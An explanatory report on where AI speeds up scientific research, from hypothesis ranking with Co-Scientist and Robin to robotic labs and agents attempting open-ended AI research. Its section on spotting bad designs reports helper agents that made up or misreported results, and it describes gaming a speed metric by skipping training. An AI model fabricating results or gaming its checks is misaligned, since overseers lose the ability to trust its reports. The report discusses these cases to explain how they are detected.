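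AI could also link fields whose researchers do not read each other's papers. Suppose kidney specialists show that the blood-pressure drug lowers a certain protein, and liver specialists show that the same protein promotes scarring. Software that extracts both facts can propose a link between the drug and scarring. *SMARTEN* mentions similar work on Alzheimer's disease that arranges known facts in a network and predicts missing links. But there are far too many possible links, so someone still has to choose which ones to test. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that 10 existing ideas can be combined in 1,023 ways, and 20 in over a million.

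The third possible gain is easing what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. Researchers have to learn what is already known in a field before they can add to it. As that knowledge grows, they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and need bigger teams to cover the same ground. *Beyond text* reports that PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers, holds over 36 million articles and gains about 2,700 a day. The burden could help explain why research productivity has fallen across many fields, a finding that Agrawal and colleagues cite, although another reason may be that the easy discoveries came first. If AI gave researchers reliable answers from neighbouring fields without years of study, it could improve their choices at every later stage.

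How much AI can reduce the burden of learning a field depends on how much researchers need to know themselves. Agrawal and colleagues argue that noticing a surprising result takes a "prepared mind", with some idea of what to expect, and a summary may not provide one. People who have never studied a field would also struggle to spot a mistake in a summary of it. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered a narrower range of topics, which gives some reason to doubt that the tools will lead people into distant fields.

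None of the tests above followed researchers long enough to measure these indirect gains. A funder could measure them by giving review tools and training to a random half of its new grant holders, then counting how many projects in each half repeated earlier work.

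## Generating hypotheses and choosing which to test

Researchers have to think of hypotheses and then choose which to test. AI has made the first step much faster. In a few minutes, a language model can list a hundred drugs that might slow liver scarring. But if each test takes twelve weeks and a batch of mice, a lab can still test only a few of them.

Choosing well matters more as the list of ideas grows. A team that can test two of its three ideas leaves out only one, even if it picks at random. If it has 300 ideas and can still test only two, its results depend almost entirely on which two it picks. Picking at random from the long list would give no better results than picking at random from a short list of the same average quality, so extra ideas help only a team that can tell good ones from bad.

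Google DeepMind (2026) calls the search for the right hypothesis "a significant bottleneck for progress". This stage takes little of a project's time, but a poor choice wastes the time spent on every later stage. Agrawal and colleagues find that AI helps unevenly within this stage. They see strong tools for designing candidates, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, but subtler ones for coming up with questions.

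In May 2026, *Nature* published descriptions of two systems that both generate hypotheses and rank them.

### Co-Scientist

Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe a Google system made of several AI agents. All of them run on the language model Gemini, but each has different instructions. A scientist types in a research goal and can add constraints, papers or ideas of their own. The agents then work in a loop:

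1. **Generate.** One agent searches the web for papers and drafts hypotheses. It also simulates debates between experts, and looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they turned out to be true.
2. **Criticise.** A second agent throws out ideas that are obviously flawed or already known. It reviews the rest against the literature, and breaks each hypothesis into assumptions that it checks one by one. A false assumption sinks the hypothesis only if the central idea depends on it.
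3. **Rank.** A third agent runs a tournament in which hypotheses meet in pairs. The leading ones go through a simulated debate of several turns, and the others get a quicker comparison.
4. **Revise.** A fourth agent repairs, simplifies and combines the leading hypotheses. Another looks for flaws that keep coming up and adds a warning to every agent's instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every hypothesis starts at 1,200 points and gains or loses points with each match. In the standard version, if A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then

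probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1 of winning a comparison. The rating measures how often the AI judge prefers a hypothesis to its rivals, which may have little to do with whether the hypothesis is true.

Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings kept rising the longer it ran. The ratings come from a judge within the system, so they mainly show that Co-Scientist gets better at producing what that judge rates highly. Biomedical experts judged outputs for only 11 goals, ranking Co-Scientist and three ordinary language models from 1 (best) to 4. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would have given it 2.5. The experts rated its output 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues say the expert evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

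They also took some of the hypotheses into the laboratory.

| Task | What experts picked from the system's output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find approved drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | 5 drugs out of the 30 ranked highest | 3 of the 5 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Find drugs with no earlier evidence against this cancer | 3 drugs | 1 of the 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
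| Find new targets for treating liver scarring | 3 targets | Drugs against 2 of the 3 reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells |

Some of the credit for the six successes in 11 attempts belongs to the experts who made the final selection. Many drugs also harm cells in a dish at a high enough dose. To measure what Co-Scientist adds, a laboratory could test three groups of drugs on the same cells: its picks, the picks of oncologists working without it, and a random draw from the same list.

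The one success in the second task, a compound called KIRA6, also looks weaker when its effects on different cell types are compared. It had half its maximum effect on one type of leukaemia cell at only 10 nanomolar, against 180 for the non-leukaemia comparison cells. But for two of the other three leukaemia types, the figures were 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would do more damage to the comparison cells than to those cancer cells.

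In another test, microbiologists asked Co-Scientist how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. They already knew the answer from their own experiments but had not yet published it. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their answer, which was that the DNA gets into new species by using the tails of different viruses. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can find a correct mechanism. It is weaker evidence that the system can choose good questions, because the microbiologists chose this one knowing it had an interesting answer.

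### Robin

Robin comes from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. The system also analyses experimental results and uses them to propose new experiments. In *Robin*, the preprint that preceded the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe using the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness.

Robin first reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms behind the disease, with a laboratory test for each. An AI judge compared every pair of proposals. The winning proposal concerned a layer of cells at the back of the eye that clears away waste by engulfing it. Robin suggested looking for drugs that make these cells engulf more.

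After a review of about 400 more papers, Robin proposed 30 existing drugs and wrote a report on each. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, which would have taken too long to judge, so the judge compared a random 300. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry-Luce model then turned the wins and losses into a ranking. It gives each drug a strength s and assumes that

probability that drug i beats drug j = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

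The software finds the strengths that best fit the results. Ranking above a strong drug counts for more than ranking above a weak one, so a drug can be ranked fairly without being compared with every other drug.

The researchers tested the top five candidates. Robin analyzed the results, picked out the compound Y-27632, and proposed a further experiment to see which genes the compound affected. Robin then used the first results to suggest more drugs. The researchers tested ten in this second round, and the best was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

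To build the judge, the team had experts compare pairs of Robin's ideas, and another AI model turned their choices into instructions for the judge. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten ideas were also in the experts' top ten. When shown the same pair twice, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, compared with 61% for the experts. Consistency is useful, but a judge can be consistent without choosing well, for example by always preferring the longer report. Agreement with experts is also useful only to the extent that the experts can predict which ideas will work.

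Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) overstate Robin's role when they claim, in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, that people ran the physical experiments but "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven". People chose the disease and told Robin what type of analysis to run. Robin suggested feeding the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads instead because those were available. People also had to turn Robin's outlines of experiments into detailed instructions.

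Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Ghareeb and colleagues mention one difference in method, a correction for background signal, but describe that signal as minimal, so it does not seem to explain the gap. Both analyses found that the drug works in cells, but a company deciding whether to pay for a clinical trial would want to know which figure is right.

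### How new the ideas are

FutureHouse says that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration, but the pieces of the idea were already in the literature. Robin's search had turned up a paper showing that Y-27632 helps RPE cells in the eye engulf waste. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, and other researchers had already suggested drugs of this class for the wet form of the disease. An earlier study, *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway*, had examined the drug's effect on inflammation in the same type of cell and discussed macular degeneration as background. Robin's contribution was to connect these facts and propose a test.

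According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the FutureHouse team accepts that the ripasudil idea was not a "move-37" moment, a reference to a 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished expert players. Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect.

Co-Scientist's proposals for leukaemia drugs also had precedents. Its most potent candidate, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients whose cancer had resisted other treatments. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. Other researchers had already explored the target of another candidate, KIRA6, in leukaemia using different drugs, and Co-Scientist rated the KIRA6 idea as only moderately novel.

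Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the ideas in the two *Nature* papers as "largely straightforward hypotheses" of the form "this drug will work for that". Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* cites two less favourable studies of chatbots. One concluded that ChatGPT-4 could make only incremental discoveries. In the other, chatbots summarised the literature on vaccines accurately but did not produce insightful hypotheses. Current systems may do better, since all of this evidence concerns older models, and even the *Nature* papers used models from around early 2025.

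Straightforward ideas can also be valuable if nobody has pursued them. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug that also protects hearing. This effect follows directly from the way the drug works, which scientists understood well by 2010, but they only discovered the effect ten years later, by screening large numbers of drugs. A system that had made the inference in 2010 could have saved most of that decade without being especially creative.

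### When researchers carry out the ideas

The experts who judged Co-Scientist's and Robin's ideas mostly rated proposals. Two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University show why such ratings can mislead.

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had 49 natural language processing researchers and an AI system write research ideas on the same topics. 79 reviewers scored the ideas without knowing which were the AI's. On a scale from 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. But when the system generated 4,000 ideas on a topic, only about 200 were distinct.

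In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out ideas from the first study. Each expert received a human or an AI idea at random, spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. Reviewers then scored the results, again without knowing each idea's source. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The sample of 43 projects is too small to establish firmly that the human ideas were better, but the study does show that the AI ideas had looked better as proposals than they turned out to be.

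This is a problem for anyone who relies on a ranking like Robin's. If experts overrate a certain kind of proposal, an AI judge that imitates them will too, and a generator optimized to score well with the judge will produce more proposals of that kind. The only real check is to compare rankings with results. Si and colleagues' studies cover AI ideas from 2024 and 2025, so a funder deciding how far to trust today's systems would need the studies repeated with current models.

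### Better choices or more tests

A laboratory that tests 40 ideas a year, of which 1 in 20 is correct, tests two correct ideas a year on average. If it chooses better and raises the rate to 1 in 10, it tests four. At the old rate, it would have to run 80 tests to reach four. Doubling the success rate therefore has the same effect as doubling the laboratory's capacity, without any extra mice or staff.

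Choosing hypotheses better also has an advantage that extra testing capacity lacks. Suppose a test gives a positive result for 80% of correct ideas and 5% of wrong ones.

| | Ideas tested | Correct ideas with a positive result | Wrong ideas with a positive result | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, 1 in 20 correct | 100 | 4 | 4.75 | 46% |
| Twice the capacity | 200 | 8 | 9.5 | 46% |
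| Better choice, 1 in 10 correct | 100 | 8 | 4.5 | 64% |

A laboratory that doubles its discoveries by testing twice as many hypotheses also doubles its false leads. If it doubles its discoveries by choosing better hypotheses to test instead, the number of false leads falls slightly, and it wastes less time following them up.

In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley made a more general version of this argument with a mathematical model of drug discovery. A company can't see early which molecules will help patients, so it chooses by their results in cells or animals. The value of these tests depends on how closely the results correlate with what happens in people. Scannell and Bosley found that when good drugs are rare, a change of 0.1 in that correlation can matter as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates.

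A simplified calculation shows why. Assume that the true values of the candidates follow a bell curve, and measure them in standard deviations above the average. The company tests N candidates and picks the one with the highest score. If r is the correlation between score and true value, and e_N is the highest score it can expect among N candidates, then

expected true value of the pick = r × e_N

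For 1,000 candidates, e_N is about 3.24. For 10,000, it is about 3.85.

| Candidates tested | Correlation of the test with true value | Expected true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 1.94 |

Raising the correlation by 0.1 gains slightly more than testing ten times as many candidates, because the top score rises very slowly with the number of candidates, while the result rises in direct proportion to the correlation. With zero correlation, the company could test a million molecules and still expect to pick an average one.

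The pharmaceutical industry has tried the alternative through high-throughput screening, in which robots test huge collections of molecules, usually to see which ones act on a particular protein. In *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* (2012), Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues reported that the cost of such tests had fallen about tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950.

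A huge increase in testing can fail to produce more drugs. Scannell and Bosley's model suggests a plausible reason, which is that a molecule's effect on an isolated protein may be a poor guide to its effect on a patient. This doesn't prove that screening was a mistake, because regulators became more cautious over the same period and each new drug had to improve on a growing stock of good old ones. Spending might have been even less productive without the robots.

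AI systems could repeat this history or avoid it. The extra hypotheses they generate help only a little, but they can also rank hypotheses, which could help a lot if the rankings predict results. The shortage of published negative results is one obstacle, because it distorts these rankings as it does literature reviews. Gottweis and colleagues list it among Co-Scientist's limitations, along with the system's reliance on open-access papers.

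Testing many ideas works better when tests are fast, cheap and accurate. A programmer who wants a faster algorithm can let AI write a thousand versions and time them all, so there is little need to guess which will be fastest. Robotic laboratories may make this approach more practical in some of chemistry and biology. The liver team can fit only about four twelve-week experiments into a year if it runs them one after another, so it will need to choose its experiments carefully for much longer.

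### Research taste

Scientists call the skill of choosing worthwhile questions and experiments "research taste". Anthropic thinks people are better at it "for now", and has tried to measure how fast AI is catching up.

Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the proposals of Anthropic's best model from November 2025 51% of the time, and those of its best model from April 2026 64% of the time.

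These figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because the company chose moments when the human had gone wrong. Claude would probably have won less often if the test had included good human decisions. Anthropic acknowledges this and uses the human choices only as a fixed standard for comparing models over time. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative for that purpose, although with 129 decisions each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. The judge was also a Claude model and may have favoured suggestions that resembled its own. A fairer test would sample moments at random and have researchers judge the proposals without knowing who made them.

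The decisions in this test are also small. Choosing the next step when a program crashes takes a different kind of judgement from deciding which disease to study. Agrawal and colleagues doubt that machines will master such judgement in the next ten years, but don't rule out that they eventually will. Kohli (2026), writing about his research at Google DeepMind, expects scientists to spend less time solving puzzles and more time posing questions.

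If taste matters most, AI could take over all the other work and still not drive progress on its own. Anthropic has three replies. The first is that breakthroughs are rare in AI, and most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, which Claude does well. The second is that research would speed up even if Claude never developed taste, because people could spend their time on direction and each steer far more work. The third is that AI may learn taste, as it learned to explain jokes and solve linguistic riddles after failing at them for a while.

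The first reply is strongest where trying again is easy. In AI research, a small experiment may take hours, so a poor choice does little harm, while the liver team loses three months. Even in AI, the largest training runs are too expensive to repeat many times, so someone has to choose which ideas to test in them.

The second reply holds as long as people can keep up with the choices. As AI does more of the work, each researcher has more results to interpret and more next steps to approve. If they choose hastily, some of the extra work will go into experiments not worth running.

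The third reply is harder to judge. AI systems learn most easily from quick, clear feedback, which a decision about a crashing program provides within hours. The results of a decision about which field to enter may take ten years to appear, and by then luck and money have also affected them. Models could therefore become excellent at choosing the next step while improving much more slowly at choosing problems. Anthropic acknowledges that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one.

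A funder could help test how well AI predicts which proposals will succeed. It could have both an AI system and its usual reviewers rank the proposals it receives, fund some of them by lottery, and compare the two rankings with the results a few years later. The proposals would have to be new, because the AI system's training data may include the results of older projects.

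## Designing experiments and running them

After choosing a hypothesis, the liver team has to design an experiment that could prove it wrong. The first decision is the method. Giving the mice the drug before any liver damage would test whether it prevents scars. Most patients see a doctor after scarring has begun, so the team should probably start the drug later.

The team also needs control mice, which get the same injury, food and handling but no drug. Livers can heal on their own, and without controls the team would credit the drug with that healing.

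The third decision is the sample size. A common rule of thumb is

mice per group = 16 × (s / d)²

where s is how much scarring varies from mouse to mouse (the standard deviation) and d is the smallest difference the team wants to detect. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual threshold for statistical significance. If d is as large as s, the team needs 16 mice per group. If d is half of s, it needs 64.

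The order of tests matters too. Suppose a one-week test on cells and the twelve-week mouse experiment would each rule out half the candidate drugs. Starting with the cells takes an average of 7 weeks per drug, because half the drugs never reach the mice, while starting with the mice takes 12.5 weeks.

A language model can do this arithmetic instantly. Choosing d is harder, because someone has to decide how large a reduction in scarring would matter to a patient.

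### How a closed loop picks the next experiment

In a closed loop, each result helps determine the next experiment, whereas a traditional plan lists all the experiments in advance. King (2024) describes machines that test hypotheses with laboratory robots, use the results to update the probability of each hypothesis, and repeat. In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments and robots carry them out in such a loop.

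If the aim is to find out which hypothesis is true, the software can choose the experiment that it expects to remove the most uncertainty. Suppose exactly one of eight genes makes a certain enzyme, and all eight are equally likely. Information theory measures the uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each hypothesis. For eight equally likely genes, H is 3 bits. The expected information from an experiment is H now minus the average H after the result. Testing one gene yields only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer will probably be no. An experiment that tests four genes together yields a full bit whichever way it turns out. Three experiments of this kind always find the gene, while testing one gene at a time takes 4.4 experiments on average and sometimes seven.

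Adam, a robot that experimented on yeast, came out of work on how to choose experiments. In an early version of the task, the software chose the experiment most likely to refute the largest number of hypotheses (*Using a logical model to predict the growth of yeast*). Experiments also differ in price, so Adam tried to match all the enzymes to their genes at the lowest total cost (*A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*). *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions* reports that this method significantly outperformed picking experiments at random. Manual experiments later confirmed Adam's conclusions (*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*).

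Often the aim is to find the best recipe, and then the software needs a different rule. In Bayesian optimisation, it fits a statistical model to the results so far. For each untested recipe, the model gives a predicted yield μ and an uncertainty σ. If the best yield so far is b, then

expected improvement = (μ − b) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − b) / σ

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z, and φ(z) is the curve's height at z. Suppose the best yield so far is 50. The model predicts 52 for recipe A, give or take 1, and 48 for recipe B, give or take 10. The expected improvement is 2.0 for A and 3.1 for B. The software tests B, even though B will probably yield less than the current best, because it has a fair chance of yielding much more. It then adds the result to the model and recalculates.

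*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a published example from 2021 in which a company's software remotely controlled robots in a government laboratory and used Bayesian optimisation to improve a test of enzyme activity. The software succeeded after trying 7% of the possible combinations of settings. In a grid of 300 combinations, that would be 21 experiments, compared with 300 for a fixed plan that covered the whole grid.

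However, a full grid is easy to beat. A statistician would normally test only a well-spaced sample of it, and with many ingredients nobody could test the whole grid. Three possible amounts of each of 20 ingredients make almost 3.5 billion combinations. A fairer comparison would give the loop and a good fixed plan the same number of experiments and see which found the better recipe.

A rising success rate is another sign that a loop is learning. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes a system that improved an enzyme used to read DNA. The share of variants that counted as hits rose from about 60% to 65% to 70% over three rounds, and the best variant made 37% fewer errors than a commercial enzyme.

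### Three self-driving laboratories

Three recent projects connect language models to laboratory robots. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues studied how yeast copes with chemical stress (*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, 2026). AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, makes, copies and reads DNA. Wu, Wang and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and *Nature* published a later version in November 2026. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks looked for a cheaper way to make protein without living cells (Smith, Wong and colleagues, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*).

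| | Chalmers | AutoDNA | OpenAI and Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What AI designed | The hypotheses and the treatments to test them | The whole procedure, including the code that runs the instruments | Which ingredients to mix, and how much of each |
| What robots did | Handled liquids, grew the yeast and took samples | Moved samples between more than 20 instruments and ran them | Mixed, incubated and measured the reactions |
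| What people did | Set the scope and safety limits, carried plates between workstations, restocked | Restocked and maintained the equipment | Wrote the robots' instructions, prepared and loaded materials, improved the DNA and cell extract |
| Baseline | Yeast given each treatment separately | Manual tests, a published manual yield, and running requests one at a time | A published recipe that cost $698 per gram of protein |

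The Chalmers system proposed far more hypotheses than the researchers tested. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them*, software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for logical patterns and combined the patterns with measurements of the chemicals in yeast cells. This produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses about 16 amino acids. The researchers chose hypotheses about five of the amino acids to test in the laboratory, and a language model designed the experiments.

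Several predictions failed. For example, glutamate did not protect the yeast from formic acid as the system had predicted. When the researchers added the new measurements, the system suggested a related compound, aminoadipate. In the next experiment, growth under formic acid improved by about 7% for each extra millimolar of aminoadipate. The result is modest, but it came from a complete loop in which a failed test led to a better hypothesis. As with Co-Scientist, researchers would need to compare the system's choices with experts' choices and random ones to find out whether it chose well.

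AutoDNA leaves more of the design to AI. Given a short request, its agents search the literature, check which reagents are in stock, write a procedure and turn it into code. In one test, an agent worked out without being told that the tubes had to stay closed during heating. It also found that its code had left out a step, an error that would have sent empty tubes to the instruments.

When AutoDNA's first attempts at making DNA gave low yields, the agents changed a washing solution and several concentrations. They then tried to shorten the reaction but stopped when the yield fell. The final yield averaged 97.7% for each letter added to the strand, close to what human researchers had published. Small differences in this figure matter because the losses compound. At 97.7%, only about a quarter of 60-letter strands come out complete.

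AutoDNA's longest task was to write data into DNA, store it and read it back. In the preprint, this took 162.9 hours and 9,365 hardware steps, and people only refilled the reagents. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026) reports that the run in *Nature* took 11,382 operations and recovered the data without error. Coordinating more than 20 instruments for a week is strong evidence that the system can run experiments reliably, but weaker evidence that it can design them well, since it reused a DNA-writing procedure from its earlier experiments.

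Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) reports that AutoDNA ran several procedures together 3.2 times as fast. In a similar test in the preprint, the system combined procedures so that robots could fill many tubes in one motion, which cut the total time from 1,435 minutes to 399. The comparison was with running the procedures one after another, but a good technician would overlap some of them, so the gain over skilled people is probably smaller.

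The OpenAI and Ginkgo project was much larger, testing 36,000 mixtures in six months. Its best recipe made a fluorescent test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the published benchmark, and produced 27% more protein per litre. Michael Jewett of Stanford University, whose laboratory had set the benchmark, called this "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

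It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5, because several things changed before performance jumped in the fourth of the six rounds. The researchers had given GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools and the paper that described the benchmark recipe, and Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the cell extract.

The extract and DNA made up more than 90% of the benchmark's cost. In the main experiments, the robots added a fixed amount of each to every mixture, both lower than in the benchmark. So part of the saving came from quantities that GPT-5 did not vary, although its recipes still had to make more protein from less extract. Smith and colleagues also took the benchmark's cost and yield from Jewett's paper. If they had run the old recipe next to the new ones, they could have ruled out differences in materials and equipment.

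None of the three projects compared its AI with skilled scientists who had the same robots and the same number of experiments. A funder who wants to know what the AI adds to a robotic laboratory should ask for that comparison.

### Research done in code

When the research is about software, AI can design an experiment, run it and use the result to design the next one, all without robots. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

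Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold speed-up as a speed-up of real AI training, because the result depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Comparing models on the same task is more useful. The later model's code ran about 17 times as fast as the earlier model's, after less than a year of progress.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave AI agents the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when an AI model that works with tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and received only the questions. They had six days, $3,000 for AI use, and separate funds for computing. The papers'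 authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Humans intervened only for matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for clearer prose. But the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both.

The agents had started well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own first ideas. They then dropped the most ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

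According to the sample-size formula, if the liver team used 16 mice per group when it needed 64, it would miss a real effect about 70% of the time, so a negative result from such a small test is a poor reason to give up on an idea.

The agents also made poor use of criticism. They sent their drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither went back to look for a better approach. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used up the budget in just over two days. It found more realistic data, but its experiments were also too small and contributed nothing new.

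Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions their own way, knew that AI had written the papers. The agents also had to produce a paper, so they could not just report that they had failed. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have released the reviews for others to check and plan to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

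### Fixed goals and open questions

In the training-code task, people had decided in advance what to measure and what counted as correct, so Claude could try a change, see whether the code ran faster, and keep or discard it. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide what evidence would answer the question. An agent that chooses badly can run every experiment correctly and still learn nothing useful.

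The strongest results so far come from projects where people defined success. The protein project had a fixed goal, the cost per gram, as did AutoDNA's attempts to raise its yield. The Chalmers system had more freedom to choose its hypotheses, but people had limited them to simple chemical interactions in yeast. When Anthropic had agents run an AI safety project, people chose the problem and the scoring rule.

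A research leader can judge which kind of project they have by asking whether someone could write the scoring rule before the work starts, and whether a top score would answer the research question. A project scored on the cost of a protein passes both tests. The liver team could score drugs by how much scar tissue is visible under the microscope, but a top score would not show whether patients live longer.

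People can often split an open question into parts with fixed goals, decide what each part should measure, and leave the rest to AI. Forecasts depend heavily on how far this can go. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research. If most of it is improving scores on known measures, AI could speed up AI development greatly while still failing tests like theirs.

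### How to notice a bad design

A reviewer can find missing controls by asking what the result would look like if the hypothesis were false. One of the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues effectively did this late in its project, when it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own method. The comparison overturned its main claim. Controls from earlier experiments can also help test a new hypothesis. When the Chalmers system proposed that the amino acid proline helps yeast resist formic acid, its database already held contradictory measurements from an experiment that had used proline as a control. The system therefore gave the hypothesis a lower priority, which saved a laboratory run.

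A gamed metric is harder to notice because the score looks good. For example, code that trains a model could run faster by skipping some of the training, so Anthropic's task includes correctness checks. Kirgis and colleagues looked for such behaviour and found no significant cases. They did find five instances where helper agents made up or misreported results, but the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

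A metric can also mislead when nobody cheats. GPT-5 optimised its recipes for a single protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test showed only six clearly, and a more sensitive one detected nine. Most of GPT-5's feedback also came from tiny wells, while the headline figures came from larger tubes, where more oxygen reaches the mixture. Of the six leading recipes, the one with the highest yield in the wells had the second-lowest in the tubes. The well measurements were noisy, but the mismatch is a reason to reserve a more realistic test that the AI does not optimise against.

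Repeating an experiment shows how much of a result is due to chance. In the protein project's first round, results from identical mixtures on the same plate sometimes varied by more than 40%. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. Ginkgo's staff then changed some of the solutions so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

Even with 17% variation between measurements, the winner of a large search will look better than it is. If all 7,809 mixtures in the last round had been equally good, their averages over four measurements would still have varied by about 8.5%, and the luckiest would have appeared roughly 32% better than the rest. Smith and colleagues measured their leading recipes again, which removes most of this exaggeration. Anyone reading about the best of thousands of AI-designed experiments should check that the reported figure comes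 from a fresh measurement.

Large errors are easier to catch than small ones. Smith and colleagues found serious design flaws in only 2 of 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, and the wells contained little besides two sugars. They produced no protein, so the mistake was obvious. An error that lowered the yield by a fifth would have looked like a mediocre recipe, so the true number of flawed plates may be higher.

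Repeating an experiment cannot catch a mistake in interpreting its results. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made dozens of new materials within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Repeating the syntheses would not have settled either question.

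## Combining the stages to find which one changes the pace most

A research leader who knows how much AI speeds up each stage still has to work out the overall effect. Two calculations can help. The first estimates how many months the project will take, which is what a patient waiting for the liver team's result wants to know. A funder with a fixed budget needs the second, which estimates how much more progress the money will buy. AI can change one of these a lot while hardly affecting the other.

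### How long a project takes

Hebenstreit and colleagues calculate calendar time with a version of Amdahl's law that separates out the time no tool can shorten:

total time = compressible time / speed-up + non-compressible time

The liver team can speed up weighing the mice, preparing the tissue and measuring the scars, but the mice still have to spend twelve weeks on the drug.

The researchers apply the formula to an imaginary three-year project, about the length of a PhD. Thinking takes 24 months and laboratory work takes 12, including 3 months of biological waiting. They assume future AI could make thinking up to 100 times as fast and the compressible laboratory work up to 25 times as fast.

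| | Thinking (months) | Compressible laboratory work | Fixed waiting | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 | 1 |
| Both twice as fast | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 | 1.8 |
| Only laboratory work, 25 times as fast | 24 | 0.4 | 3 | 27.4 | 1.3 |
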